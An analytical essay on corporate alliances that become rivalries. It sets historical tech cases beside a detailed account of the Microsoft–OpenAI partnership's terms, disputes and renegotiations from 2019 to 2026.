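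*Intended and unintended termination of international joint ventures* (Makino, Chan and colleagues, 2007) classifies about 90% of joint venture terminations as unintended and only 10% as cases where the venture had served its purpose. Research alliances look less bleak, at least when their endings are sorted into three categories instead of two. *Termination outcomes in research alliances* (Reuer and Zollo, 2005) counts 15% of endings as successes and 34% as failures. In the remaining 51%, the contract had expired or one partner had withdrawn.

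*Strategic technology alliance termination* (Sadowski and Duysters, 2008) reports a much higher failure rate. Managers said that 38 of 48 technology alliances (79%) had ended unintentionally without meeting their goals, while eight had ended after achieving them. But Sadowski and Duysters looked for alliances with information about termination, so 79% can't be the chance that a new technology alliance will fail. Their interviews are more useful for explaining why alliances failed. Managers blamed disappointing commercial results for 25 of the 38 failures and disappointing technical results for 13.

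Partners may foresee even an "unintended" end to their alliance. Hanisch explains in *Can't we just get along?* that some alliance contracts let a partner leave after a specified event, and others for any reason. Companies include these terms partly so that they can pursue better opportunities.

All these figures are for ventures that ended, and most endings don't create a rival. If one partner buys the venture, there may even be fewer competitors than before. But rivalry does make an ending more likely. *When Competition Eclipses Cooperation*, a study of joint ventures in electronics, found that ventures were significantly less likely to survive if the partners competed elsewhere. The risk of failure rose for some years and then fell. Bruce Kogut studied 92 manufacturing ventures in the United States for Chief Executive's *Why Joint Ventures Die So Quickly* and found them more stable when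 the partners had other agreements that a break-up would put at risk.

### IBM and Microsoft

In 1980 IBM, then the largest computer company in the world, wanted to bring out a personal computer in about a year. To save time, it bought the main parts from other companies. Intel supplied the processor, and Microsoft, which had about 40 employees, supplied the operating system, the basic software that other programs run on. Microsoft didn't have an operating system to sell, so it bought one from a small Seattle company and adapted it.

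IBM's licence was not exclusive, so from the start Microsoft had the right to sell the same system to other manufacturers under the name MS-DOS. At first there were hardly any to sell it to, because a machine needed a small built-in program, the BIOS, to run software written for the IBM PC, and IBM owned that program. In 1982 Compaq announced a computer with a compatible BIOS that it had written without copying IBM's code. Other manufacturers followed, and they all needed MS-DOS. Microsoft depended heavily on IBM at the beginning of the decade, but by the end of it could sell to nearly the whole PC industry.

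IBM and Microsoft became closer before they split. In 1985 they agreed to develop a successor to MS-DOS together, later called OS/2, and the first version came out in 1987. Microsoft also kept working on Windows, which ran on top of MS-DOS. Windows 3.0, released in May 1990, sold millions of copies while OS/2 sold slowly. Microsoft then had little reason to keep developing an operating system with IBM. The partners divided up the work that autumn and had ended joint development by 1992. Microsoft turned the version of OS/2 it had been writing into Windows NT.

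IBM continued developing OS/2 alone after the break-up and became a competitor to Microsoft. It had rights to much of Microsoft's code, which it used to make OS/2 run Windows programs. But customers preferred Windows because it had the most software, and programmers kept writing for it because it had the most customers. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson, who heard the US government's competition case against Microsoft, found in 1999 that OS/2 had peaked at about 10% of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible PCs. In 1996, IBM stopped trying to win over software developers.

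While it competed with Microsoft, IBM still needed Windows for the computers it sold. Judge Jackson found that Microsoft had pressed IBM to stop supporting competing software and, when IBM refused, had charged it more for Windows than it charged other large manufacturers. IBM got its Windows 95 licence fifteen minutes before the launch event began. IBM's dependence on Microsoft became more harmful once they were competitors, because Microsoft then had a reason to treat IBM badly.

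Microsoft gained experience from working with IBM, but its strength came from being able to sell to other manufacturers. AI executives also compare their own partnerships to this one. In 2022, Satya Nadella worried that Microsoft could end up in IBM's position in its partnership with OpenAI.

### Nintendo and Sony

Sony made the sound chip for Nintendo's Super Famicom console, known in the West as the Super Nintendo. In 1988 the companies agreed that Sony would also develop a CD-ROM drive for the console and a machine called the Play Station that would play both cartridges and discs. CDs were cheap to make and held far more than a cartridge. Nintendo needed Sony's technology, and Sony needed Nintendo's games and market position.

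The contract has never been published, and most of what is known about it comes from interviews with people involved. By their account, it gave Sony control over licensing games on the new discs. That was a serious concession, because Nintendo earned much of its money by controlling who could publish games for its consoles and charging publishers for each cartridge. Sony would collect that income instead if games moved to CD.

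Nintendo's president, Hiroshi Yamauchi, decided he could not accept this and secretly approached Philips, Sony's rival in electronics. In June 1991 Sony presented the Play Station at a trade show in Chicago. The next day Nintendo announced it would work with Philips instead. Nintendo and Sony kept negotiating for about a year, but Sony eventually gave up on a shared machine.

Ken Kutaragi, the engineer behind the sound chip, persuaded Sony's management to build its own console. The PlayStation went on sale in Japan in December 1994 and eventually sold more than 100 million units. Nintendo never released a CD drive for the Super Nintendo, and its next console still used cartridges. The break-up added a third strong competitor to a market led by Nintendo and Sega. The number stayed at about three, since Sega stopped making consoles in 2001 and Microsoft entered the market the same year.

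Sony lost little by leaving because its investment was easy to reuse. A compact disc drive works equally well in any console, and the engineers could take their experience with them. Sony had already made home computers and published games, so it is hard to say how much it learned from Nintendo, but Nintendo did leave it with a team, a half-finished project and a grievance.

### Apple and Google

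When Apple launched the iPhone in 2007, its maps came from Google and its browser used Google's search engine. Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, sat on Apple's board. Google expected a growing share of searches to happen on phones and needed phone makers to let users reach its services.

Google bought Android, a start-up developing a phone operating system, in 2005, about two years before Apple released the iPhone. Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive at the time, later testified that the company had worried Microsoft might come to control phones as it controlled PCs. Google ended up using Android to compete with Apple, its partner on the iPhone.

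The first Android phone appeared in 2008. Schmidt left Apple's board in August 2009, when Apple said that Google was entering more of its core businesses. Maps then became the main point of conflict. From 2009 Google offered spoken turn-by-turn directions on Android phones, but not on the iPhone. According to press reports, Google wanted more prominent branding in return for the feature, and Apple was unwilling to give it. Apple bought several small mapping companies and in September 2012 replaced Google's maps with its own. The new maps had so many errors that Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, apologised and suggested that customers try competitors' apps. Poor as it was, Apple's replacement led Google to bring its maps back to the iPhone that December as a separate app, now with spoken directions.

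Google and Apple kept their search agreement while they competed. To be the default search engine in Apple's browser, Google paid Apple a share of the advertising revenue from searches made there. Judge Amit Mehta, who ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, put the payments for 2022 at about $20 billion. He found that the prospect of losing this money discouraged Apple from launching its own search engine.

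The number of competing smartphone platforms rose and then fell. Nokia, BlackBerry, Microsoft, Palm and Apple all had their own operating systems when Android arrived. Apple and Google's quarrel added one strong platform, but the success of Android and Apple's iOS eliminated most of the others. Within about a decade, almost every new smartphone ran one of the two.

| | IBM and Microsoft | Nintendo and Sony | Apple and Google |
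|---|---|---|---|
| Who depended on whom | Microsoft on IBM at first, later IBM on Microsoft | Nintendo on Sony for CD technology, Sony on Nintendo for games and customers | Apple on Google for maps and search, Google on Apple for access to iPhone users |
| Contract term that mattered | Non-exclusive licence to the operating system | Control over licensing games on CD | Terms for map features, and revenue share for search |
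| What triggered the break | Success of Windows 3.0 in 1990 | Nintendo's deal with Philips in 1991 | Android phones from 2008, then the dispute over spoken directions |
| Competitors before and after | One more PC operating system from 1992, until IBM gave up in 1996 | Two leading console makers, then three | Five main phone systems, then six, then two |
| What continued | IBM still bought Windows | Very little | Search payments |

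### Why Microsoft and Intel stayed partners

The IBM PC also brought together Microsoft and Intel. For decades most PCs combined Windows with an Intel processor, and neither company made a serious attempt to sell the other's main product. Microsoft has since designed chips for its own data centres, and Windows also runs on AMD and Qualcomm processors, but the two companies have not become competitors in PC processors or operating systems.

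In the mid-1990s Intel, then Microsoft's partner, wrote software that would let its processors handle sound and video without relying on Windows. Judge Jackson found that in August 1995 Bill Gates told Intel's chief executive, Andy Grove, that Intel could not count on Microsoft's support for its next processors while it developed software that competed with Windows. Intel backed down. The partnership held partly because Microsoft threatened Intel, and the threat was credible because Intel would have struggled to sell chips that Windows did not support.

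Money may partly explain the rest. PC manufacturers paid Microsoft for Windows and Intel for processors, so the two partners didn't have to negotiate a price with each other, and neither could take control of a shared licence or revenue. They still disagreed, since each wanted the other to charge PC manufacturers less. But that was easier to tolerate than Nintendo's discovery that its supplier would collect its royalties.

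The PC also accounted for most of both companies' earnings. In Khanna and colleagues' terms, the common benefits were large and the private benefits were small. That was not true of the other alliances. PCs were a small part of IBM's business, consoles were a small part of Sony's prospects in 1988, and Google made its money from advertising.

Neither company would have gained much by learning from the other, because a chip factory costs billions of dollars and Windows was valuable mainly for the programs that ran on it. Intel also seems to have limited its own learning on purpose. Arora and colleagues mention it among companies that set up internal barriers to keep one department from sharing what partners told it with others. As in their model, partners who trust a company not to copy them may tell it things they would hide from anyone else.

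### What these cases can tell us about AI

People remember these break-ups because the new competitors became famous. The Chicago trade show would be little remembered if Sony's console had failed. Most of the alliances in Lunnan and Haugland's sample were still running after five years, but few people write histories of a lasting alliance between two Norwegian engineering companies. The cases here can show how partners become rivals, but they greatly exaggerate how often it happens and how well the new rivals do. Microsoft and Intel are also unrepresentative, because they were included here for having lasted.

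Some features of these alliances should carry over to AI partnerships. When a developer signs a contract, its freedom to sell to others can be worth little but become very valuable later, as Microsoft's did. When partners compete while still trading with each other, the more dependent one may suffer. Control over who sells the product can matter more than the price of any component, so which cloud providers are allowed to offer which models deserves close attention.

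A cloud company can learn how to train a large model by working with a developer, but the developer can't acquire several gigawatts of data centres that way. Even if both learn equally fast, the cloud company gets closer to independence. Ending the partnership may not stop the learning. A study summarised by the Spanish business school Esade found no relevant drop in the knowledge that firms acquired from partners after their alliances had ended.

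The AI market is less likely to lose competitors the way these markets later did. IBM's OS/2 failed because it lacked programs, and phone makers with few apps failed for much the same reason. Businesses can switch between AI models more easily than between operating systems, so a former partner's model could survive with a modest share of customers. The cost of training may still reduce the number of developers, which would favour former partners that are already rich.

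AI partners also hold more of each other's shares and secrets than the earlier partners did. IBM owned no shares in Microsoft and gained nothing when Windows succeeded without it. A cloud company with a stake in its AI partner would gain from that partner's success, which should make a break-up less bitter. But some cloud companies already have a licence to their partner's technology, so they can learn openly what Nypro tried to keep from Vistakon. IBM's experience suggests such a licence is worth less than it appears, since IBM had Microsoft's code and still could not sell OS/2.

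Amazon and Microsoft each have a stake in more than one developer. Arora and colleagues show that when a company can learn from one partner and finish the project with another, both partners have reason to withhold what they know. They also show that if the partners know much the same things, the company gains little by copying the second, so each partner has less to lose by sharing. Amazon and Microsoft probably face both effects.

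## Microsoft and OpenAI from 2019 to 2026

In its partnership with OpenAI, Microsoft was in roughly the same position as IBM in 1980. It was the large company with the customers, and it relied on a much smaller one for an important part of its technology. Unlike IBM's managers in 1980, Microsoft's managers knew how such a deal could end.

Microsoft and OpenAI have announced their main terms in summaries and kept the contracts themselves largely private. Many details come from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI in 2015 and left in 2018. He accused its leaders of abandoning their charitable mission with Microsoft's help. The technology news site GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from the case and notes that they are a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims. The documents are good evidence of what executives were thinking at the time, but other emails might give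 a different impression.

The trial ended on 18 May 2026, when the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late (Fortune, 2026). The judge accepted the finding and, according to Tolomia (2026), cleared Microsoft as well as OpenAI. Musk said he would appeal. Because the case was decided on a deadline, the verdict doesn't settle what the two companies owed to OpenAI's original mission.

### What Microsoft got for its money

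OpenAI began on Amazon's cloud and moved to Microsoft's in 2016, attracted by what Sam Altman, now its chief executive, called a $50 million "compute donation" over three years. In 2017 it asked for 10,000 servers with Nvidia's latest chips to train a system that could play the video game Dota 2. Microsoft's cloud executives thought they would lose too much money on the deal, so OpenAI went to Google. Early in 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning like any other supplier of chips. The description was fair, because neither side had yet spent much that would lose its value if they separated.

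Scott changed his mind in 2019, after comparing how Microsoft and Google trained their models. He wrote in an email to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that he "got very, very worried" about how far behind Microsoft was. Bill Gates, the company's co-founder, wanted Microsoft to build its own AI, but Nadella and Scott decided that OpenAI's research on large language models was more promising.

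In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option to invest a second billion. In return it became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and received a licence to use OpenAI's technology commercially. Major decisions, including mergers and changes to OpenAI's structure, needed the approval of investors who had contributed most of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85% of it, so it could block a restructuring even though it had no seat on the board.

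Microsoft took an exclusive licence to OpenAI's GPT-3 model in 2020. In March 2021 it agreed to invest up to $2 billion more, which it kept secret until January 2023, when it announced a further $10 billion. Amy Hood, its chief financial officer, had expected most of the profit to come from selling cloud services, because OpenAI capped what its investors could earn. But the cap was generous, and in January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent the board a memo projecting a $92 billion return on a total investment of $13 billion. Quartz reported that Michael Wetter, who works on Microsoft's acquisitions and investments, testified that the company had collected about $9.5 billion in revenue through the relationship.

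### Nadella's worry about dependence

In April 2022, while Microsoft was preparing the $10 billion investment, Nadella wrote to his executives that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. Musk's lawyer produced the email when Nadella testified in May 2026. Nadella wrote it seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so he was worried about the partnership before it had produced a popular product.

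GeekWire reports that Nadella called the investment a "one-way door", meaning it would be hard to reverse. Microsoft couldn't build separate supercomputers for OpenAI and itself, so it gave OpenAI scarce computing power that its own AI teams could have used. Nadella testified that Microsoft was outsourcing much of its core development and "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI".

Leaving its own researchers without the machines was a relationship-specific investment for Microsoft, though a less visible one than a data centre. If the partnership had failed, Microsoft could have rented the machines to somebody else, but it couldn't have recovered the years its researchers had spent without them. Nadella said he therefore wanted access to the intellectual property from the partnership, and wanted Microsoft to keep building its own knowledge.

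According to *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), Microsoft's contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly an AI system as capable as a person at most mental work. The bar was reportedly to last until 2030. A separate term capped the total computation Microsoft could use to train a model. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called the cap "a big limitation" for a company of its size. Microsoft could still develop smaller language models and systems for images and voice.

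Microsoft therefore had a licence to OpenAI's technology but couldn't use it to build a full replacement. Arora and colleagues' model of knowledge sharing, in which a company can benefit from limiting what it could do alone with its partner's knowledge, helps explain this restriction. OpenAI had good reason not to show its methods to a much richer company that was free to copy them. But the limits also made Microsoft more dependent on OpenAI, and Microsoft gave up more by keeping to them as OpenAI's technology improved.

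### The AGI clause

OpenAI had its own protection against Microsoft. When it announced the 2019 investment, it said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", which implied that Microsoft would have no commercial rights to anything more advanced. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording from then on.

The definition of AGI was a problem from the start. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That may be a reasonable goal for a research laboratory, but lawyers would struggle to apply it because it doesn't specify which jobs count, how to compare a system with a person, or how long the system has to keep outperforming.

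The 2023 contract reportedly added a financial test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI only once its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. Microsoft would therefore lose its rights only when OpenAI's technology could earn enough to pay Microsoft everything it was due. The partners could still disagree about whether OpenAI had met the test, because it required only the ability to generate the profits, which they would have to forecast.

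*As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Microsoft reportedly feared that OpenAI would declare AGI early, on the strength of one impressive model. That fear is hard to reconcile with the profit test, which should have made an early declaration difficult to defend. Perhaps Microsoft doubted that the test would hold up in court, or the reports leave out part of the contract. Either way, the clause meant that OpenAI could use the threat of declaring AGI in negotiations, and the threat became more credible as the models improved.

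### The board crisis of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, warned Nadella and Scott only 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. By that night the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its head of research had resigned, and many other employees were threatening to follow. Nadella testified that the board should have contacted him beforehand, and called its handling of the firing "amateur city" (Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*).

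Within about a day Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and his colleagues. Microsoft estimated that hiring the whole team would cost roughly $25 billion, mostly to match the pay and shares they would leave behind. Nadella said in a deposition that hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that losing them to a competitor would have been worse. He didn't have to hire them, because Altman returned as OpenAI's chief executive the following week under a new board.

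Microsoft also helped choose that board. Altman sent Nadella, Scott and Smith possible names, and Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Scott called Greene a "strong, strong no", according to GeekWire. Nadella said at the trial that OpenAI could have ignored his advice.

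The crisis showed that Microsoft had put $13 billion into a company whose directors could remove its management without consulting Microsoft, and whose value could disappear in a weekend if its staff left. The licence protected Microsoft's access to existing technology, but it couldn't ensure that researchers would stay to produce the next model. This risk differs from hold-up in the economists' sense, because nobody at OpenAI used the crisis to demand better terms from Microsoft.

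Four months later Microsoft hired Suleyman, along with Karén Simonyan and other researchers from Inflection, the AI start-up he had founded. The timing suggests that the crisis made Microsoft more eager to have its own experts, but doesn't prove it, since Nadella had already wanted more independence in 2022 and Suleyman's first job was to run consumer products.

### The October 2025 agreement

At the end of 2024 OpenAI announced that it would replace its capped-profit structure and become a public benefit corporation, a company that can issue ordinary shares but also has a stated public purpose. Its next round of funding, led by the Japanese investor SoftBank, depended on finishing the change by the end of 2025. The change also needed the consent of Microsoft, which was in a strong position because it had no deadline of its own.

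Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, estimated that OpenAI was worth $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, estimated $353 billion. The companies signed a preliminary agreement in September 2025 and closed the deal on 28 October, at an implied value of $500 billion for OpenAI. OpenAI (2025) summarizes the terms.

Microsoft received about 27% of the new company, worth about $135 billion. Its share would have been 32.5% without OpenAI's recent funding rounds. Microsoft's returns were no longer capped, so it had more to gain from OpenAI's success in the very long run.

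OpenAI could no longer decide alone that it had achieved AGI. An independent panel of experts would have to verify its declaration, although the companies did not say who would choose the experts or what test they would apply. Verified AGI would end Microsoft's exclusive rights, but its licence to models and products would last until 2032 and include models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".

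Microsoft could see OpenAI's confidential methods for developing models only until 2030, or until the panel verified AGI if that came first. Its rights to a model's architecture and weights were separate and lasted longer. (Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run it.) The summary is less clear about models that OpenAI builds only for its own use. It lists them as an example of research property, which suggests that Microsoft can see them until 2030, but Nolan understood the agreement to withhold the weights of research models. The difference could matter a great deal if OpenAI's best models are unreleased.

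Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before anyone had declared AGI, its models had to stay within computing thresholds. The companies described these thresholds as much larger than the systems used to train the leading models at the time. The new limit was looser than the old cap on model size and applied only in that case.

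OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. Other companies' software uses OpenAI's API to send requests to its models, and Azure remained the only cloud for the API except for US national security customers. OpenAI could offer its other products on any cloud and develop some products with third parties. It could also release models with public weights if they met certain capability criteria. Microsoft got no rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.

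Zeus Kerravala, a technology analyst quoted by Nolan, thought that Microsoft had traded cloud exclusivity, "something it was struggling to meet anyway", for long-term access to OpenAI's technology. Six days after the deal closed, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business. Kerravala seems right about computing, but Microsoft's freedom to pursue AGI was at least as important for the future of the partnership, because it removed the main term that had kept Microsoft from becoming a frontier developer.

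### The Amazon deal and the April 2026 amendment

The terms that kept OpenAI from selling through Microsoft's competitors lasted six months longer. On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced Amazon's investment, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that nothing in the announcement changed their agreement.

Their explanation was that Azure was the exclusive cloud for "stateless" API requests, in which the model keeps no memory of earlier exchanges. Azure would handle these requests even if they came from a product that OpenAI had built with Amazon. Frontier, the business platform that Amazon was to distribute, would also run on Azure. Amazon could therefore sell a product that ran in its competitor's data centres, and Microsoft would collect its usual share of the revenue from OpenAI's deals with other clouds. The contractual definition of AGI stayed the same.

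The distinction may have been legally sound, but it would have been awkward to maintain. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a user's behalf, need to remember what they have done, so a growing share of the business was likely to fall outside the stateless category. The partners would then have had to argue over where each new product belonged. Incomplete contracts usually cause trouble in this way, because technology changes and the contract's categories stop matching what companies sell.

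On 27 April the partners ended their exclusive arrangement. Microsoft agreed to let OpenAI sell its products on any cloud and, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026), stopped paying OpenAI a share of the revenue it earned from reselling them.

| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | To 2032, exclusive until AGI | To 2032, non-exclusive |
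| Access to research methods | To 2030, or verified AGI if sooner | Not mentioned |
| Deciding whether AGI exists | OpenAI declares it, experts verify it | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft's own AGI work | Allowed, with computing thresholds if it uses OpenAI's technology | Not mentioned |
| Where OpenAI can sell | API on Azure only, with one exception; other products anywhere | Any cloud, but normally on Azure first |
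| OpenAI's purchases of computing | $250 billion more from Azure, no right of first refusal | Microsoft remains primary cloud partner |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Share of revenue until verified AGI | Same share until 2030, with a total cap |

OpenAI described the new payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. The new terms certainly remove the effect of AGI on the revenue share, and the new licence has a fixed end date and no exclusivity that AGI could end. The partners did not disclose the cap on payments, but GeekWire cites a report by The Information that puts it at $38 billion.

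The announcement leaves unclear whether the October terms on research access still apply. If they do, verified AGI would still end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's methods, and the clause would survive only in that provision. If the partners abolished the expert panel, access might last until 2030, or they might have renegotiated it. The status of the computing thresholds is also unclear, because they applied until AGI was declared. If there is no longer a procedure for declaring it, the thresholds might have lapsed or might never expire. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the contract still limits how large a model Microsoft can train with OpenAI's help.

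In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and said it marked the beginning of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). The product announcement was not a contractual declaration of AGI, and a panel might have rejected one. But under the October terms OpenAI would have had a strong financial reason to make one, since a successful declaration would have ended its payments to Microsoft. OpenAI had given up that option less than five months earlier in exchange for a cap on the payments and the freedom to sell anywhere.

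### Microsoft's own models

Microsoft began to use its new freedom within days. On 6 November 2025 Suleyman announced a superintelligence team that he would lead, with Simonyan as chief scientist and researchers from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn that Microsoft now had "a best-of-both environment", in which it could both work closely and compete with OpenAI. He expected the team to need "a good year or two" to produce frontier models, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*.

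Microsoft made its first large release on 2 June 2026, with seven models for reasoning, programming, images, speech and transcription. In *Building a hill-climbing machine*, Suleyman (2026) described the goal as "long term self-sufficiency for Microsoft and our partners". The main reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, was medium-sized, and Microsoft compared it with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 rather than with the largest models on the market. Human judges who didn't know which model they were reading preferred Microsoft's. According to Lockwood, MAI-Thinking-1 has one trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them at a time, and Microsoft trained the underlying model on 8,192 Nvidia chips.

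Suleyman stressed that Microsoft had built every component itself and had not used distillation, the training of one model on another's output. He presented this as a guarantee of quality for business customers. Building the models this way may also benefit Microsoft contractually, since the October thresholds covered only models that used OpenAI's intellectual property.

By July, Microsoft had started replacing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with its own for some product features. Citing Bloomberg, Stan (2026) says in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* that Microsoft did this where its own models were cheaper or where customers needed their data to stay in a certain place. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models still handled most requests in Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

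On 15 October, Suleyman told employees that Microsoft had trained a better base model than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using a quarter of the computing power, according to Ehsan's *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s* (2026). Microsoft had announced the model, MAI-Base-2, earlier that day. 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese account based on Business Insider's reporting, gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, with 80 billion active at a time. It also reports that Microsoft ran the comparison privately, using technical information it held about OpenAI's models.

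A base model has completed only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text and other data. Developers then train it to follow instructions and carry out tasks, so a company with a good base model can still end up with a worse product. Suleyman was also comparing Microsoft's newest model with an older OpenAI model, since OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra six weeks before he spoke.

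Better evidence followed in November. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers publish a common measure of how well their models predict text, called log-perplexity, as a basis for shared safety limits. Lower scores are better. Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*, reports that Microsoft's model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test and that OpenAI's newest models scored below 0.8. Suleyman now described Microsoft's model as "in the same ballpark" as the model behind GPT-5.6 Sol, a more modest claim than he had made to staff. Microsoft appears to have come close to the frontier, though somewhat behind OpenAI, within the time Suleyman had predicted.

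Microsoft is also competing on price. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) introduced another set of models on 17 November, including a programming model that Microsoft said had 98% of the quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price. That would be a good bargain for many business customers, even if OpenAI's best model is better.

### Testing the explanations

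OpenAI's need for computing power explains well why Microsoft lost control over the supply. Microsoft had found OpenAI's requests too expensive as early as 2017, and by 2022 it couldn't build enough capacity for both companies. OpenAI turned to Amazon within a week of ending Microsoft's right of first refusal. Three years after OpenAI had relied on only one provider, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that using several gave the company "compute certainty".

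The April amendment is harder to explain by a shortage of computing, because OpenAI could already buy capacity from anyone. The amendment gave OpenAI the right to sell its models through other clouds, which brings in customers rather than chips. The two motives overlap, though, because a cloud company that expects to sell OpenAI's models has more reason to invest in OpenAI and build data centres for it, as Amazon did.

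Hold-up is harder to demonstrate. Nadella may have been worried about OpenAI's market power when he wrote his email about IBM, since IBM's main mistake was to let Microsoft sell the same operating system to everyone else. People often treat the email as proof that Microsoft feared hold-up, but his testimony about computing power fits hold-up better, because it describes a sacrifice that Microsoft couldn't reverse.

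The 2025 negotiations come closest to the textbook case of hold-up, with Microsoft in the stronger position. OpenAI had spent six years building a business inside a structure it couldn't change without Microsoft's consent, and it needed the change by a deadline. Microsoft agreed once it had secured a longer licence, protection from the AGI clause and the freedom to compete. The fit is imperfect, though, because Microsoft used a right that OpenAI had knowingly granted in 2019 and gave up a good deal in return. A partner with a veto would probably have bargained in much the same way even if neither side had invested in the relationship.

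Microsoft negotiated to keep seeing OpenAI's methods until 2030, even as its own improved. This is evidence against the idea that learning drove the partners apart, because Microsoft should then have become less interested in those methods. It also hired experienced researchers from several other companies, who could have brought much of the necessary knowledge with them. Learning from OpenAI probably sped up Microsoft's progress, and its private information clearly helped it judge how well it was doing. No published evidence shows how much MAI-Base-2 depends on what Microsoft learned from OpenAI. One test would be whether Microsoft falls behind after its research access ends.

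The partners' products have overlapped since at least early 2023, partly because Microsoft helped OpenAI build a business that would later compete for Microsoft's customers. In 2022 Altman told employees that OpenAI needed $100 million in revenue to justify Microsoft's next investment, and OpenAI expanded its sales team and its business for corporate customers. After ChatGPT appeared, Nadella urged Altman to start charging for it soon. The exclusive terms survived more than three years of this overlap, so the overlap can't fully explain the break. But it made the terms hurt OpenAI more each year, because OpenAI had more products to sell and more customers on other clouds.

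Regulatory pressure is the least supported explanation for the changes to the partnership's terms. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged OpenAI's restructuring, and California obtained commitments on charitable assets, safety and keeping the company in the state. Neither attorney general is known to have asked for an end to Microsoft's exclusivity. Competition regulators were also examining the partnership, and their scrutiny may have made exclusive terms less attractive, but nothing in the trial record or the announcements links it to a particular change.

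The dates help separate these explanations. Nadella's worry about dependence came before ChatGPT, the board crisis and most of the competition between the two companies' products, so none of those can have started it. But Microsoft didn't set out to build frontier models until October 2025, when the bargaining over OpenAI's restructuring led to a contract that allowed it.

Microsoft's behaviour since then suggests a motive beyond fear of OpenAI. By October 2025 it had added Anthropic's Claude models to Microsoft 365 and Excel, so it could have protected itself from a difficult partner by dividing its business between the two suppliers, without paying to train its own models. Instead, it trained its own, used them to replace Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's, and offered them to outside customers at lower prices.

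## Other AI partnerships that split, and some that have lasted

Microsoft and OpenAI had exclusive terms to argue over, but most other splits in frontier AI began as disagreements between colleagues. Several of today's AI developers exist because people left OpenAI.

### People who left OpenAI

According to OpenAI, Elon Musk left the organization mainly because of a dispute over control. In 2017 Musk and the other founders agreed that a charity could not raise the billions of dollars they expected to need. According to emails that OpenAI published in 2024, Musk wanted a majority of the shares in a new for-profit company, control of its first board and to be its chief executive. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of the other founders, objected that this could give him absolute control over AGI. OpenAI says that Musk then withheld money he had promised and that another donor had to cover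 salaries. When he left the board in February 2018, OpenAI said he wanted to avoid a conflict with Tesla's AI work.

Musk says the dispute was about money and a broken promise to run OpenAI as a charity, and he later sued over it. He also talks about safety, but his record on it is mixed. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in the same month he set up xAI to train one. He had left OpenAI five years earlier, and ChatGPT had come out a little over three months before, so ChatGPT's success probably influenced the timing more than the old quarrel did.

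Anthropic is a clearer case of a split over how to develop AI. Siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei founded it in 2021 with other former OpenAI researchers to build a rival focused on safety and business customers, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*. Dario Amodei has denied that he left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. In a 2024 interview, he said he and his colleagues had their own view of how to develop AI carefully, and that it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision. OpenAI announced his departure in friendly terms and mentioned no dispute. Its prediction that the new venture would do more research and less product development turned out to be badly wrong.

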